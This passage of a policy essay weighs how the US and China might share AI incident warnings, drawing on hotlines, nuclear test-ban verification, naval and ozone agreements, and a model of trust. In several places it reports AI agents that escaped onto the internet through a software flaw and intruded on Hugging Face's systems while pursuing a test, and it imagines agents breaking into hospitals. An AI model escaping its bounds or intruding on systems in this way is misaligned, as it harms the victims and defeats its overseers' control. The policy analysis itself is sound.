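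Beijing could save most of this time by asking Washington for help. At hour 14, Chinese officials could send the address of the rented computer and the times of the intrusion, and Washington could ask the main laboratories to search their logs. Engineers already puzzled by their network traffic might find a match within an hour or two. But Chinese officials would have to admit that a hospital was in trouble and that they didn't know who was responsible. If an American intelligence agency was behind the intrusion, asking would also alert the agency that the intrusion had been detected.

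If a Chinese agent entered an American hospital's computer systems, the steps would be similar as long as the agent ran on the Chinese laboratory's own computers. If someone else had downloaded the model and run it elsewhere, the laboratory would have no logs to search, and Beijing might truthfully say it didn't know what had happened.

### Telling an accident from an attack

A government's notice that an incident was an accident proves little, because a government that had ordered an attack could send the same notice. The notice is useful only if honest governments are more likely to send it than dishonest ones.

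Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 20% chance that an incident was a deliberate American attack rather than an accident. Suppose Washington would send a notice of an accident within a day after 80% of accidents, and would falsely do so after 20% of attacks. A notice should then lower the officials' estimate to about 6%, and a day without one should raise it to 50%.

But if American laboratories usually need more than a day to discover an accident, a notice might arrive in time after only 20% of accidents and 5% of attacks. A notice would be as reassuring as before, but a day of silence should raise the estimated chance of an attack only from 20% to about 23%. These figures are invented, but they show why Beijing needs to know roughly how quickly American laboratories notice their own failures. Officials who expected an answer within hours could take silence as a sign of guilt when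 the laboratory simply hadn't discovered the accident yet. After the nine days in July, they should infer very little from a day of silence.

Details that the receiver can check are more useful than assurances. If Washington lists the times of the intrusion and the accounts the agent used before Beijing has mentioned them, Beijing can tell that the message comes from someone with access to the agent's logs. An attacker would have the same logs, so this doesn't rule out an attack. It would help more if Washington said what the agent had been told to do and the hospital's records matched. OpenAI (2026) said its models were "hyperfocused" on solving a test, and a spy would have little use for the answers to a test. The intrusion would look more like an accident if the agent had ignored the medical files of senior officials and searched the hospital for test answers.

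Beijing could also look at what was happening elsewhere at the time. An intrusion at one hospital during a period of low tension is easier to explain as an accident than intrusions at a dozen power stations during a military crisis.

Even honest accounts of an incident can conflict. The Record found that OpenAI and Hugging Face described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI mentioned stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face said the attack began with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's chief executive still said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Chinese officials would have less reason to assume good faith, so a first notice of an incident should make few claims and mark which are guesses.

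The victim also needs to be able to check what happened. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the attack and tried to analyze them with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained attack code. It switched to a Chinese open-weight model that it ran itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. A hospital's IT staff would probably need outside help to do this kind of analysis.

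### Warnings, lessons and databases

"Sharing incidents" can mean an urgent warning, a later exchange of lessons or a shared database. The channel agreed in September seems to cover only warnings.

| | Urgent warning | Exchange of lessons | Shared database |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Within hours | Weeks or months later | Continuously |
| Contents | What happened, where, whether it has stopped | Causes, failed safeguards, repairs | Many incidents, described in the same format |
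| Disclosure | Little | A great deal | Little for each incident, but it adds up |
| Trust | That the receiver will check before retaliating | That the receiver won't exploit the weaknesses | That both sides keep reporting honestly for years |

A warning reveals the least information about an incident. The US could warn China about an escaped AI agent without naming the model or explaining how the agent escaped, because China wouldn't need those details to disconnect the server running it.

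An exchange of lessons would have to explain how OpenAI's agents escaped, which makes the worry about helping a rival serious. The agents got onto the internet through a flaw in widely used software that stores program packages, and OpenAI told the software's maker about it. Two governments could leave such a flaw out of their exchange until the software's maker had fixed it.

Whoever discloses an incident also decides how much to reveal. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. Nobody could have learned about the German wiki from a review of that week. A government that received such a review from a rival would have to wonder what happened outside the chosen dates. The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel nonetheless recommends that the two governments talk directly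 about the incidents and risks they have seen and what they learned from them. They could begin with cases that are already public, where each side can compare the other's account with what it knows.

A shared database needs hardly any trust if it contains only published incidents, but then it adds little to existing archives. A confidential one would be more informative, but each side would have to trust that the other was not leaving out its worst cases. Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots report their mistakes to NASA instead of to the regulator that can punish them, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. The US and China have no such intermediary, although both might accept an outside body that removed the names of companies and models from reports.

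### Three earlier channels

The best-known hotline grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when letters between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, traces the hotline agreement to an American working paper of December 1962 on how accident, miscalculation or failure of communication could lead to war. The two governments signed the agreement in June 1963, and the line opened that August.

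The Washington–Moscow hotline carried typed messages in each sender's own language, which gave the other side's translators an exact text. The two governments exchanged encryption tapes through their embassies and used a commercial Norwegian cipher machine, so neither had to reveal its own equipment. They also sent test messages every hour.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was entering the war. A notice about an AI agent would also be meant to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

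The 1963 hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union provided for use "in time of emergency" but did not define an emergency. In 1971, the two countries promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The hotline had worked for eight years without a specific duty to use it because a few people around the two leaders decided when to send a message. In an AI incident, a company engineer may have to make the first decision about whether to report it, and engineers need a clearer rule.

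After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to give notice when an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another state's safety. The state must report the time, place and nature of the accident at once and add details later. Each state names a contact point and can mark information it sends as confidential.

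The convention, which both the United States and China have joined, settles most of the questions that the AI channel leaves open. It shows that rival governments can agree quickly on a detailed procedure after a disaster that frightened them all. Compliance is less certain. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which researchers traced to the southern Urals, near the Russian nuclear plant at Mayak. Russia denied that an accident had happened there and sent no notice. It could also have argued that the case fell below the threshold, because the levels over Europe were too low to be dangerous.

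Neighbouring countries can detect radiation themselves, but an intruder on a computer network can route its traffic through several countries, which makes the source harder to identify and a voluntary notice more valuable.

The United States and China have their own precedent in the Defense Telephone Link, a line between their defence ministries that they agreed to set up in 2008. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to use the line to reach his counterpart, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, as Kimmel recounts. Beijing later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for talks. American officials had also failed to reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China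 explore alert system for AI safety*.

The equipment worked in 2023, but Beijing refused the call to show displeasure after the US shot down its balloon. Kimmel fears that it could leave an AI hotline unanswered in the same way. But China gave up little by refusing that call, while a government that refused a warning about its own hospital would be hurting its own patients. Questions are more likely than warnings to go unanswered, because the government being asked may be at fault.

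The channel's design can help a little. A typed message, unlike a voice call, arrives even if no one at the other end wants to talk. If duty officers routinely acknowledged every message, silence could carry a political meaning only if a minister ordered them to stop.

### Whether a channel needs trust or principles

Lim and Kok quote two analysts with different views on whether trust must come first. George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, said of the wider AI talks that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao said that the notification system did not require the two sides to establish strategic trust first, because it was based on vulnerabilities both already recognized.

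The precedents support Sun's view on warnings, since neither suggests that friendly relations are necessary or sufficient. The Soviet Union and the United States opened their hotline less than a year after coming close to nuclear war. The US and Chinese defence ministries had met regularly for years before the balloon crisis, but China still didn't answer Austin's call.

A channel does need a narrower kind of trust. The sender has to believe that the receiver won't immediately use the notice against it, and the receiver has to believe that notices are usually true. Governments can build this trust by first using the channel for minor incidents whose details both can verify. A leaked notice might damage that trust more than several unanswered messages would. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful when tensions rose, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protected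 sensitive information.

Chen's view is more persuasive for an exchange of lessons, because the lessons would help an adversary. Even there, general trust may matter less than a rule about which details each side can leave out.

Sharing incidents would require very little agreement on principles. The two governments would only have to agree on which events to report, and a list of examples would be enough. If an American AI agent posted banned political material on Chinese websites, Beijing might regard this as a serious incident, while Washington would regard the posts as speech. The governments could avoid this likely dispute by limiting the list to intrusions into hospitals, power grids and similar systems.

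Even a narrow procedure can take a long time. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), the two militaries were still working in November on the crisis communication memorandum that Beijing had announced in September, and differing views within the American administration had slowed progress. The militaries had a forum for this work, a working group that met that month.

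The AI channel may face similar delays within each government, but each could set up several parts of it without the other's agreement. The United States could require AI laboratories to report escaped agents within hours and name an office to receive the reports. China could extend its rules to cover damage that Chinese AI agents cause abroad. Both measures would be useful even if the other government never responded, because agents that can break into hospital computer systems abroad could also do so at home.

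## Which came first when earlier rivals cooperated?

Bucknall and colleagues open their paper on AI with a Cold War precedent. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped their governments bring an arms control treaty into force. The two governments had signed that treaty fourteen years before the experiment, so the precedent could support starting with either technical work or a political agreement.

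Several other cases are also hard to classify, but they differ in what the details exposed and in how long the cooperation lasted.

| Case | What came first | What the details exposed | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts on test detection, 1958 | Technical work | Soviet territory, to foreign staff and inspectors | A partial test ban without inspections |
| Seismic stations and joint measurements, 1986–90 | A treaty limit from 1974, then technical work | Test sites and the size of explosions | Seismic stations |
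| Basic Principles of Relations, 1972 | Principles | Nothing | Very little |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Working rules | Very little | The rules and a yearly review |
| Ozone treaties, 1985 and 1987 | Principles, with a plan to negotiate details | Production figures | Binding cuts |
| US–China understanding on cyber theft, 2015 | A principle | Nothing | Possibly a fall in intrusions for a few years |
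| US–China nuclear laboratory exchanges, 1990s | Technical work | Weapons scientists, to each other | Some later work on guarding nuclear material |

### Experts who agreed before their governments did

In the mid-1950s, Washington and Moscow both saw a need to discuss a nuclear test ban, but they disagreed about the order. Moscow wanted to stop testing first and set up monitoring later, because it thought inspections without a treaty would help American spies. Washington feared secret Soviet tests and wanted monitoring first.

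In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts, calling such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that Soviet officials took this to mean that a nuclear test ban would follow, while American officials thought the experts would find out whether a ban was feasible. So the two governments agreed to begin with technical work partly because they understood its purpose differently.

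The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Their hardest problem was telling an underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards, so the ground should first move upwards at every monitoring station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move downwards at some of them. The experts needed clear records from several stations around each event to use this difference.

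Two American physicists calculated that about 650 stations could identify 90% of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT). The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations. The head of the British delegation suggested 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted a system based on his plan.

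This detailed agreement would have exposed a good deal. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for the CIA, the Soviet Union would have had 15 to 20 posts on its territory, each with 30 or more staff. Soviet delegates also agreed to allow foreign observers on Soviet aircraft that collected radioactive dust, and accepted in principle that inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious events. But the experts did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted an inspection after every unidentified event, while Moscow wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

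The technical work also changed minds. Many American delegates had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a weak system so it could test in secret. Scoville writes that the Western delegates he spoke to had all abandoned this view by the end, because the Soviets kept pressing for a system that could detect very small explosions. He predicted that Moscow would openly break a moratorium rather than risk being caught cheating, and it openly broke one three years later.

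Critics at home had not attended the conference. The physicist Edward Teller complained that the experts had not discussed deliberate evasion, and he and others considered the conference a Soviet propaganda victory.

The agreement began to break down when the negotiators met again in January 1959. The experts had relied on data from a single underground nuclear explosion, and the United States had since measured more. The chief American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that earthquakes resembling a given explosion might be ten to fifteen times more common than the experts had thought. The system would therefore work reliably only for explosions above about 20 kilotons, instead of five.

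American scientists then calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Anyone designing a monitoring system has to study how to defeat it, but Soviet officials were outraged. They asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend time and money on ways to cheat. They also refused to consider the new earthquake data, saying the Americans had used different instruments than the experts had specified. A second technical group met late in 1959 and could not agree on a joint statement, so the American, British and Soviet delegations each attached their own views.

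Staffing was another problem. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva*, the Soviet delegate objected in February 1959 to international staff at control posts, even in countries without nuclear weapons, such as India and Sweden. But the negotiators spent more time on how many inspections a year each country would have to accept. The figures below come from Richards and Zavales and from Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

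| Date | Inspections a year that Washington wanted in the Soviet Union | Inspections that Moscow would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |
| July 1963 | None, for a partial ban | None |

By February 1963 the two sides were only four or five inspections a year apart, a gap they could presumably have closed if the number had been the main obstacle. The number was specific enough to argue over, but the dispute was mainly about whether to allow inspectors in and whether to stop testing at all. Khrushchev regarded any inspection as an opening for spies, and Kennedy administration officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the US State Department's official history. Richards and Zavales think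 the Senate would probably have rejected a complete ban even if Moscow had accepted the American number.

The science was also much less certain than the negotiators realized. In 1959 an American government seismologist told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be impossible to tell apart from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the true number was about zero.

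An agreed limit could also have meant different things in different places. In 1960 Washington proposed allowing underground tests that produced seismic signals below magnitude 4.75, and Moscow accepted the threshold. Later measurements gave these relations between magnitude *m* and explosive yield *Y* in kilotons:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Eastern Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union later built its main underground test site. Although both governments had accepted the same magnitude limit, Soviet weapons designers would have been limited to a quarter of the American yield.

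In July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British envoys that he would allow no inspections. They replied that they preferred a ban on all nuclear tests but would accept one without inspections that covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Ten days later the three governments agreed on a treaty on those terms, which left underground testing legal. They could watch for the banned tests from outside each other's territory, so they dropped the control posts and inspectors from the plan.

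This supports the view that governments resist details that expose them to a rival. But American and Soviet weapons designers also wanted to keep testing, so the negotiators might have left underground tests out of the treaty even with perfect seismometers. The US military made an extensive underground testing programme one of its conditions for supporting the treaty, and over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

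*Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organization CNA, describes the voluntary halt in testing that accompanied the talks as a success that ended in failure. The halt lasted nearly three years, under two American presidents, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. An American panel later concluded that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research for the new tests during the halt.

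The technical work had a more lasting effect on seismology. The American government had been spending about $0.7 million a year on the field. After the problems in Geneva, it raised this to about $18 million a year, as a scientific panel had recommended. The money helped build a worldwide network of about 125 standardized stations, which supplied evidence for the theory that continents move. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, without the system designed in Geneva. Most of the research that might have saved the negotiations was done after they had failed.

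### Measuring explosions together

When the two countries tried technical cooperation again in the 1980s, they already had the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in July 1974. It had five short articles and limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, according to the text in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1974). Each side would check the other's tests with its own equipment, without inspectors.

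Van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification* that the two leaders wanted an achievement because they couldn't finish a larger arms agreement in time for their summit. The limit on nuclear tests was also high enough to disturb few American plans. The director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon offered 100. Kissinger raised the figure to 150 after the defense secretary insisted. Both countries could test much larger bombs until the limit took effect in 1976.

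The order of steps in the treaty then created a deadlock. American seismologists had based their formula for converting magnitude into yield mostly on explosions in Nevada, where hot rock weakens seismic waves. The formula therefore overestimated explosions elsewhere, for example giving 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska. To correct it, American experts needed the true yields of some Soviet explosions. Under the 1974 agreement, the two countries would exchange that information only after both had ratified the treaty. The US Senate twice failed to complete ratification, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

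In 1977 an American scientific panel agreed that a correction was needed but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Largely as a result, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations from 1981 until 1990. Van der Vink and Paine find that all the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit, given normal measurement error.

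Scientists outside government got around the deadlock. On 28 May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, by Berger, Brune and colleagues, dates the first Soviet station to 9 July, six weeks later. The NRDC expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year, according to its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986).

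The project could start quickly partly because it revealed little at first. The Soviet Union conducted no nuclear tests between August 1985 and February 1987, so there were no Soviet nuclear explosions to record. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that when the first station opened, the Soviet government had not decided whether the Americans could keep recording if tests resumed, and that the project's American organizer suspected Soviet officials did not want precise measurements. In September 1987 the two teams tested their instruments with three large chemical explosions, which involved no weapon secrets.

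Even a private project needed government permission. The Reagan administration would give Soviet seismologists access to the proposed sites in Nevada only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred way of measuring yield. To use CORRTEX, engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and engineers estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens.

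In September 1987, the two governments agreed in principle on a joint experiment but could not agree on the method, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. They settled the arrangements over the following months, and on 17 August 1988 the Americans set off a bomb in Nevada with Soviet scientists present. The explosion was meant to help the two sides agree on effective checks for the 1974 treaty, according to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). The second explosion followed in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

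The United States and the Soviet Union each had to let the other's weapons scientists work at its test site, close to a nuclear device, but both governments limited what the visitors could learn. The American explosion's only purpose was to demonstrate the measuring equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set*. It cost $25 million. The two teams worked together better than many participants had expected, and Soviet officials even let the Americans bring their own drilling rig to Kazakhstan.

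The results did not settle the technical argument. CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at roughly 155 to 163 kilotons, which appeared to break the treaty, while Soviet seismologists measured 140 from far away. The readings were compatible, since CORRTEX had an expected error of about 30%. The experiment was also part of an American campaign for CORRTEX, which the US government had long argued was better than seismology. On the day of the second explosion, the White House declared that the experiments had shown CORRTEX worked and that Moscow should now accept its routine use, according to a second statement in the Reagan Library (1988).

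In 1990 the two governments replaced the thin 1974 arrangements with a long verification protocol. It defines 32 terms, down to the smallest acceptable rock sample. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, each side could use CORRTEX-style measurements or seismic stations in the other's country. Each side could also inspect tests between 35 and 50 kilotons, and larger tests if it had chosen not to use the CORRTEX-style method. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously, and it took effect on 11 December 1990.

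The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the scientists' cooperation with making ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine, by contrast, argue that verification was never the real obstacle, because combining several types of seismic wave would have measured yields well enough. Combining three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, reduces the error to a factor of about 1.5. In their view, the Reagan and Bush administrations used the technical dispute to delay a complete ban. CORRTEX suited that purpose because engineers have to install the cable before an explosion, so the method can't detect secret tests. Paine worked for the NRDC, which had campaigned for a complete ban, but a former Pentagon official who opposed one described the strategy in similar terms in 1988.

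Both accounts could be true. The joint work produced rules that the Senate accepted, and it may also have diverted attention from a more ambitious treaty. The rules came too late to matter much for Soviet testing. The Soviet Union carried out its last test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the protocol took effect, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet explosion under the new rules.

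The NRDC's seismic stations are a better candidate for a lasting success than the more famous experiment. In April 1988, American universities and the US Geological Survey agreed with the Soviet Academy to build a larger network, and the NRDC's project was its clearest forerunner. By about 1993, eleven of the new network's stations were operating across the former Soviet Union.

### Two agreements from one summit

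Relations between rivals change so much that it is hard to tell whether an agreement failed because of its design or because relations were poor at the time. The Moscow summit of May 1972 allows an unusually close comparison because the same two governments signed a broad statement of principles and a set of working rules within four days.

In the Basic Principles of Relations, signed on 29 May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev promised restraint and said neither country should seek "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other". They did not define "advantage" or set up a body to discuss complaints. American officials hoped Moscow would interfere less in conflicts in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Soviet leaders thought peaceful coexistence allowed them to support revolutionary movements there, and they valued the text mainly because it treated the Soviet Union as an equal.

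The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed on 25 May, covered a much smaller problem. American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. Under the agreement, captains may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. They must use agreed signals, and ships shadowing others must avoid hindering or endangering them. The two navies meet every year to review incidents.

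The agreements soon faced the same crisis, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. Moscow had learned of the plan shortly beforehand and did not warn Washington directly. Later in the war Brezhnev suggested that Soviet troops might intervene alone, and the United States put its forces on alert worldwide. Each government could accuse the other of seeking an advantage, and the Basic Principles gave them no way to settle the question. The principles had even less influence on later disputes over Angola and Ethiopia, or on the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

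During the same war, the two countries had about 150 naval vessels in the Mediterranean, some following each other at close range, but they avoided a serious collision. By American counts, dangerous incidents at sea fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s. The yearly reviews continued after the invasion of Afghanistan, when Washington cut many other contacts. Russia took over the agreement when the Soviet Union broke up.

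The naval rules may have lasted longer than the Basic Principles because naval officers had a way to review complaints. They could bring photographs and logs to the next review and discuss a particular manoeuvre. Diplomats had no comparable procedure for deciding whether arms shipments to Angola broke the Basic Principles. The difference between working rules and principles may not be enough to explain the result, since the naval rules were also vague in places. Soviet negotiators had wanted minimum distances between ships, but the American navy refused, so captains still had to judge how close was too close.

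The comparison controls for the date, the leaders and the general state of relations, but the subjects differ. Neither navy had much to gain from an accidental collision, whereas each government thought it could gain a lot from influence in the Middle East. Sailors on both sides could also see most violations for themselves and already followed international rules for avoiding collisions. A detailed agreement on rivalry in Africa might have failed as badly as the Basic Principles did, because the governments wanted incompatible things.

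The naval agreement did not grow out of the principles. Washington proposed talks on naval incidents in 1968, and the two navies had been negotiating since October 1971. The negotiators had nearly finished before the leaders endorsed any principles, though the summit gave them a deadline. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, settled the principles separately, in private talks with Soviet leaders in the weeks before the summit.

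### Principles that led to details, and one that didn't

The ozone treaties are the best case for starting with principles. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, and to cooperate on research. They set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals thought to damage the layer. Governments disagreed over which limits to adopt, and each side favored those that suited its existing policies. The United States and several allies wanted to ban most uses of CFCs in aerosol sprays, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity.

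The governments left this disagreement out of the Vienna Convention, but they asked the United Nations Environment Programme to organize negotiations on a protocol and aimed to finish by 1987. They had therefore gone beyond a shared statement by scheduling work on the details they left out. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments and experts then held workshops on the costs and effects of different controls before formal bargaining began in December 1986.

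In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community adopted the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Members had to report their production and trade figures and restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined. Poorer countries had an extra ten years to comply. In 1990 members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. China joined the protocol the following year.

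Production of CFCs has almost ended worldwide. The protocol's later cuts were much deeper than the original ones, which critics argue required little of the main producers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. The protocol probably lasted because chemical companies found substitutes, the fund paid for part of the transition, and members could tighten the limits as the evidence improved.

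Outsiders could also check the result. The members had exchanged production figures, but in 2018 scientists reported that air samples showed emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. Beijing took action against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

The US–China understanding on cyber theft began with a principle too. In September 2015, Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. They did not promise to stop other spying. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in 2014, and US officials were considering sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. The presidents also set up ministerial talks on cybercrime, first held that December,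 and a hotline for problems with individual requests for help with cybercrime cases.

Evidence suggests that intrusions fell, but the decline began in 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, which makes it harder to attribute to their agreement. FireEye, an American security company, counted about 60 intrusions by suspected Chinese groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. Another company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts against seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the agreement.

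The charges against the officers, Xi's reorganization of the Chinese military and his campaign against corruption may all have contributed to the decline. Some hacking also seems to have moved from the military to China's civilian intelligence service, whose operators were better at hiding. Security companies count only the intrusions they detect, so part of the decline may be due to intrusions they missed.

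The improvement didn't last. By late 2018, a senior American cybersecurity official said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits, and prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers over a campaign that had continued into that year. Beijing denied the accusations. Commercial intrusions appear to have stayed lower from about 2014 to 2016 and returned to a serious level by 2018. The agreement may have extended the quieter period, but it probably did not start it.

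Kimmel calls the promise unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". If a Chinese agency copied the design of an aircraft engine, Washington might see it as theft for a Chinese manufacturer, while Beijing could say its military wanted to understand a rival's aircraft. An investigator could establish who took the files and still not know why. In the ozone case, scientists only needed to know whether CFC-11 was in the air, not why it was made.

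### The laboratory exchanges

The United States and China have also tried technical cooperation on nuclear security. In the mid-1990s, scientists from the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began exchanges with the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. They discussed how to verify arms control agreements and how to guard and track nuclear material. In July 1998 they jointly demonstrated protective equipment at a research institute in Beijing.

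Preventing the theft of uranium was useful to both countries. It involves locks, sensors and accounting, which engineers can explain with little reference to weapons and without discussing warhead designs. But the people exchanging this information also knew how to build warheads, so critics could treat the contact itself as a danger.

In May 1999 a US House committee published the Cox Report, which alleged that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads and warned that visits and exchanges gave Chinese scientists opportunities to collect secrets. China denied the theft, and several American scholars criticized the report's evidence and reasoning in a detailed assessment published by Stanford University.

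American intelligence agencies had concluded a month earlier that China had obtained some classified weapons information by spying. No public evidence established that the information had leaked through the exchanges. But the laboratories now faced an espionage scandal, and few politicians wanted to defend inviting more Chinese weapons scientists. The exchanges ended that year.

The Cox Report may not have been the only reason the exchanges ended. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade came less than three weeks before the report was published, and Beijing suspended several security talks in response. It is therefore hard to say whether the exchanges would have survived either event alone.

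Similar work between American and Russian laboratories lasted for about two decades. The US government had a more urgent reason to continue the Russian work, because it feared that poorly guarded Soviet nuclear material would reach terrorists or other governments. The Chinese programme covered the same subject and involved some of the same American laboratories, so the subject alone can't explain why it ended so much sooner. Cooperation with China on guarding nuclear material later resumed through civilian agencies, and the two countries opened a training centre in Beijing in 2016. This suggests that changing the participants can revive a project even when the technical subject stays nearly the same.

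### How far these cases can be trusted

Seven cases are too few to show which order works best. Suppose six were comparable, three that began with technical work and three that began with principles. Suppose also that the order made no difference and three of the six were bound to last anyway. There would still be a 1 in 20 chance that all the technical projects lasted and all the principles failed. The actual record is more mixed than that, since the ozone principles led to a lasting agreement, while the Geneva system and the laboratory exchanges began with technical work and failed.

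People also remember these cases because something important happened. Historians have written about the Joint Verification Experiment and the Cox Report, but few would notice engineers who exchanged safety manuals for years without trouble. The cases are also not independent, because American officials in the 1980s knew about the earlier disputes over test detection, and some of the same technical questions came up again.

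Some cases also have no clear starting point. The 1958 experts met after Moscow had announced a halt to testing, so a political step had already made the technical work urgent. If one starts with the 1974 treaty, the Joint Verification Experiment belongs with the cases that began with principles. A researcher could probably support either order by choosing the starting dates.

Nuclear testing is also a poor guide to AI because it is easier to detect from abroad. Seismic stations anywhere in the world can detect an explosion of 150 kilotons, so each side in the 1980s could check its rival's reports against independent measurements. An AI laboratory can train a model, or discover that a model has a dangerous ability, without producing any signal that a foreign government can measure. Satellites may show a large data centre but not what its computers are doing.

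In 1988 the US and Soviet governments owned the bombs and the test sites, and employed most of the people they needed. Private companies now build most of the strongest AI models and hold the test results and incident logs. They also have commercial secrets to protect from each other and from foreign governments. The NRDC's project is closer to this situation, since a private group brought its own instruments and could start within weeks. But it studied a government activity that seismometers could detect from a distance, and the Soviet seismologists who came to choose sites in Nevada still couldn't visit them because of visa restrictions.

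## Should trust-building forums come before technical work?

Earlier rivals tried starting with forums and starting with technical work, and neither order worked reliably. It may help to ask how much trust a particular project needs, because governments that already have that much have no reason to hold more meetings first.

### How much trust a project needs

The political scientist Andrew Kydd examines this in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In a simple version of his model, two governments each decide whether to cooperate on a project. A government gets R if both cooperate, P if both refuse, T if it exploits a partner that cooperates, and S if its partner exploits it. A government is trustworthy if R is greater than T, meaning it would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it.

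Suppose a trustworthy government thinks there is a probability p that its partner is trustworthy too, and expects the partner to cooperate only if it is. Cooperating then gives it pR + (1 − p)S on average, and refusing gives it pT + (1 − p)P. It should cooperate if

p ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

With R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 0.5. If being exploited is much worse, so that S = −5, the threshold rises to about 0.86. The first set of payoffs might describe comparing written test procedures, and the second letting a rival's engineers use a model without its safeguards. A government that put the chance of its rival being trustworthy at 60% would agree to the first project and refuse the second.

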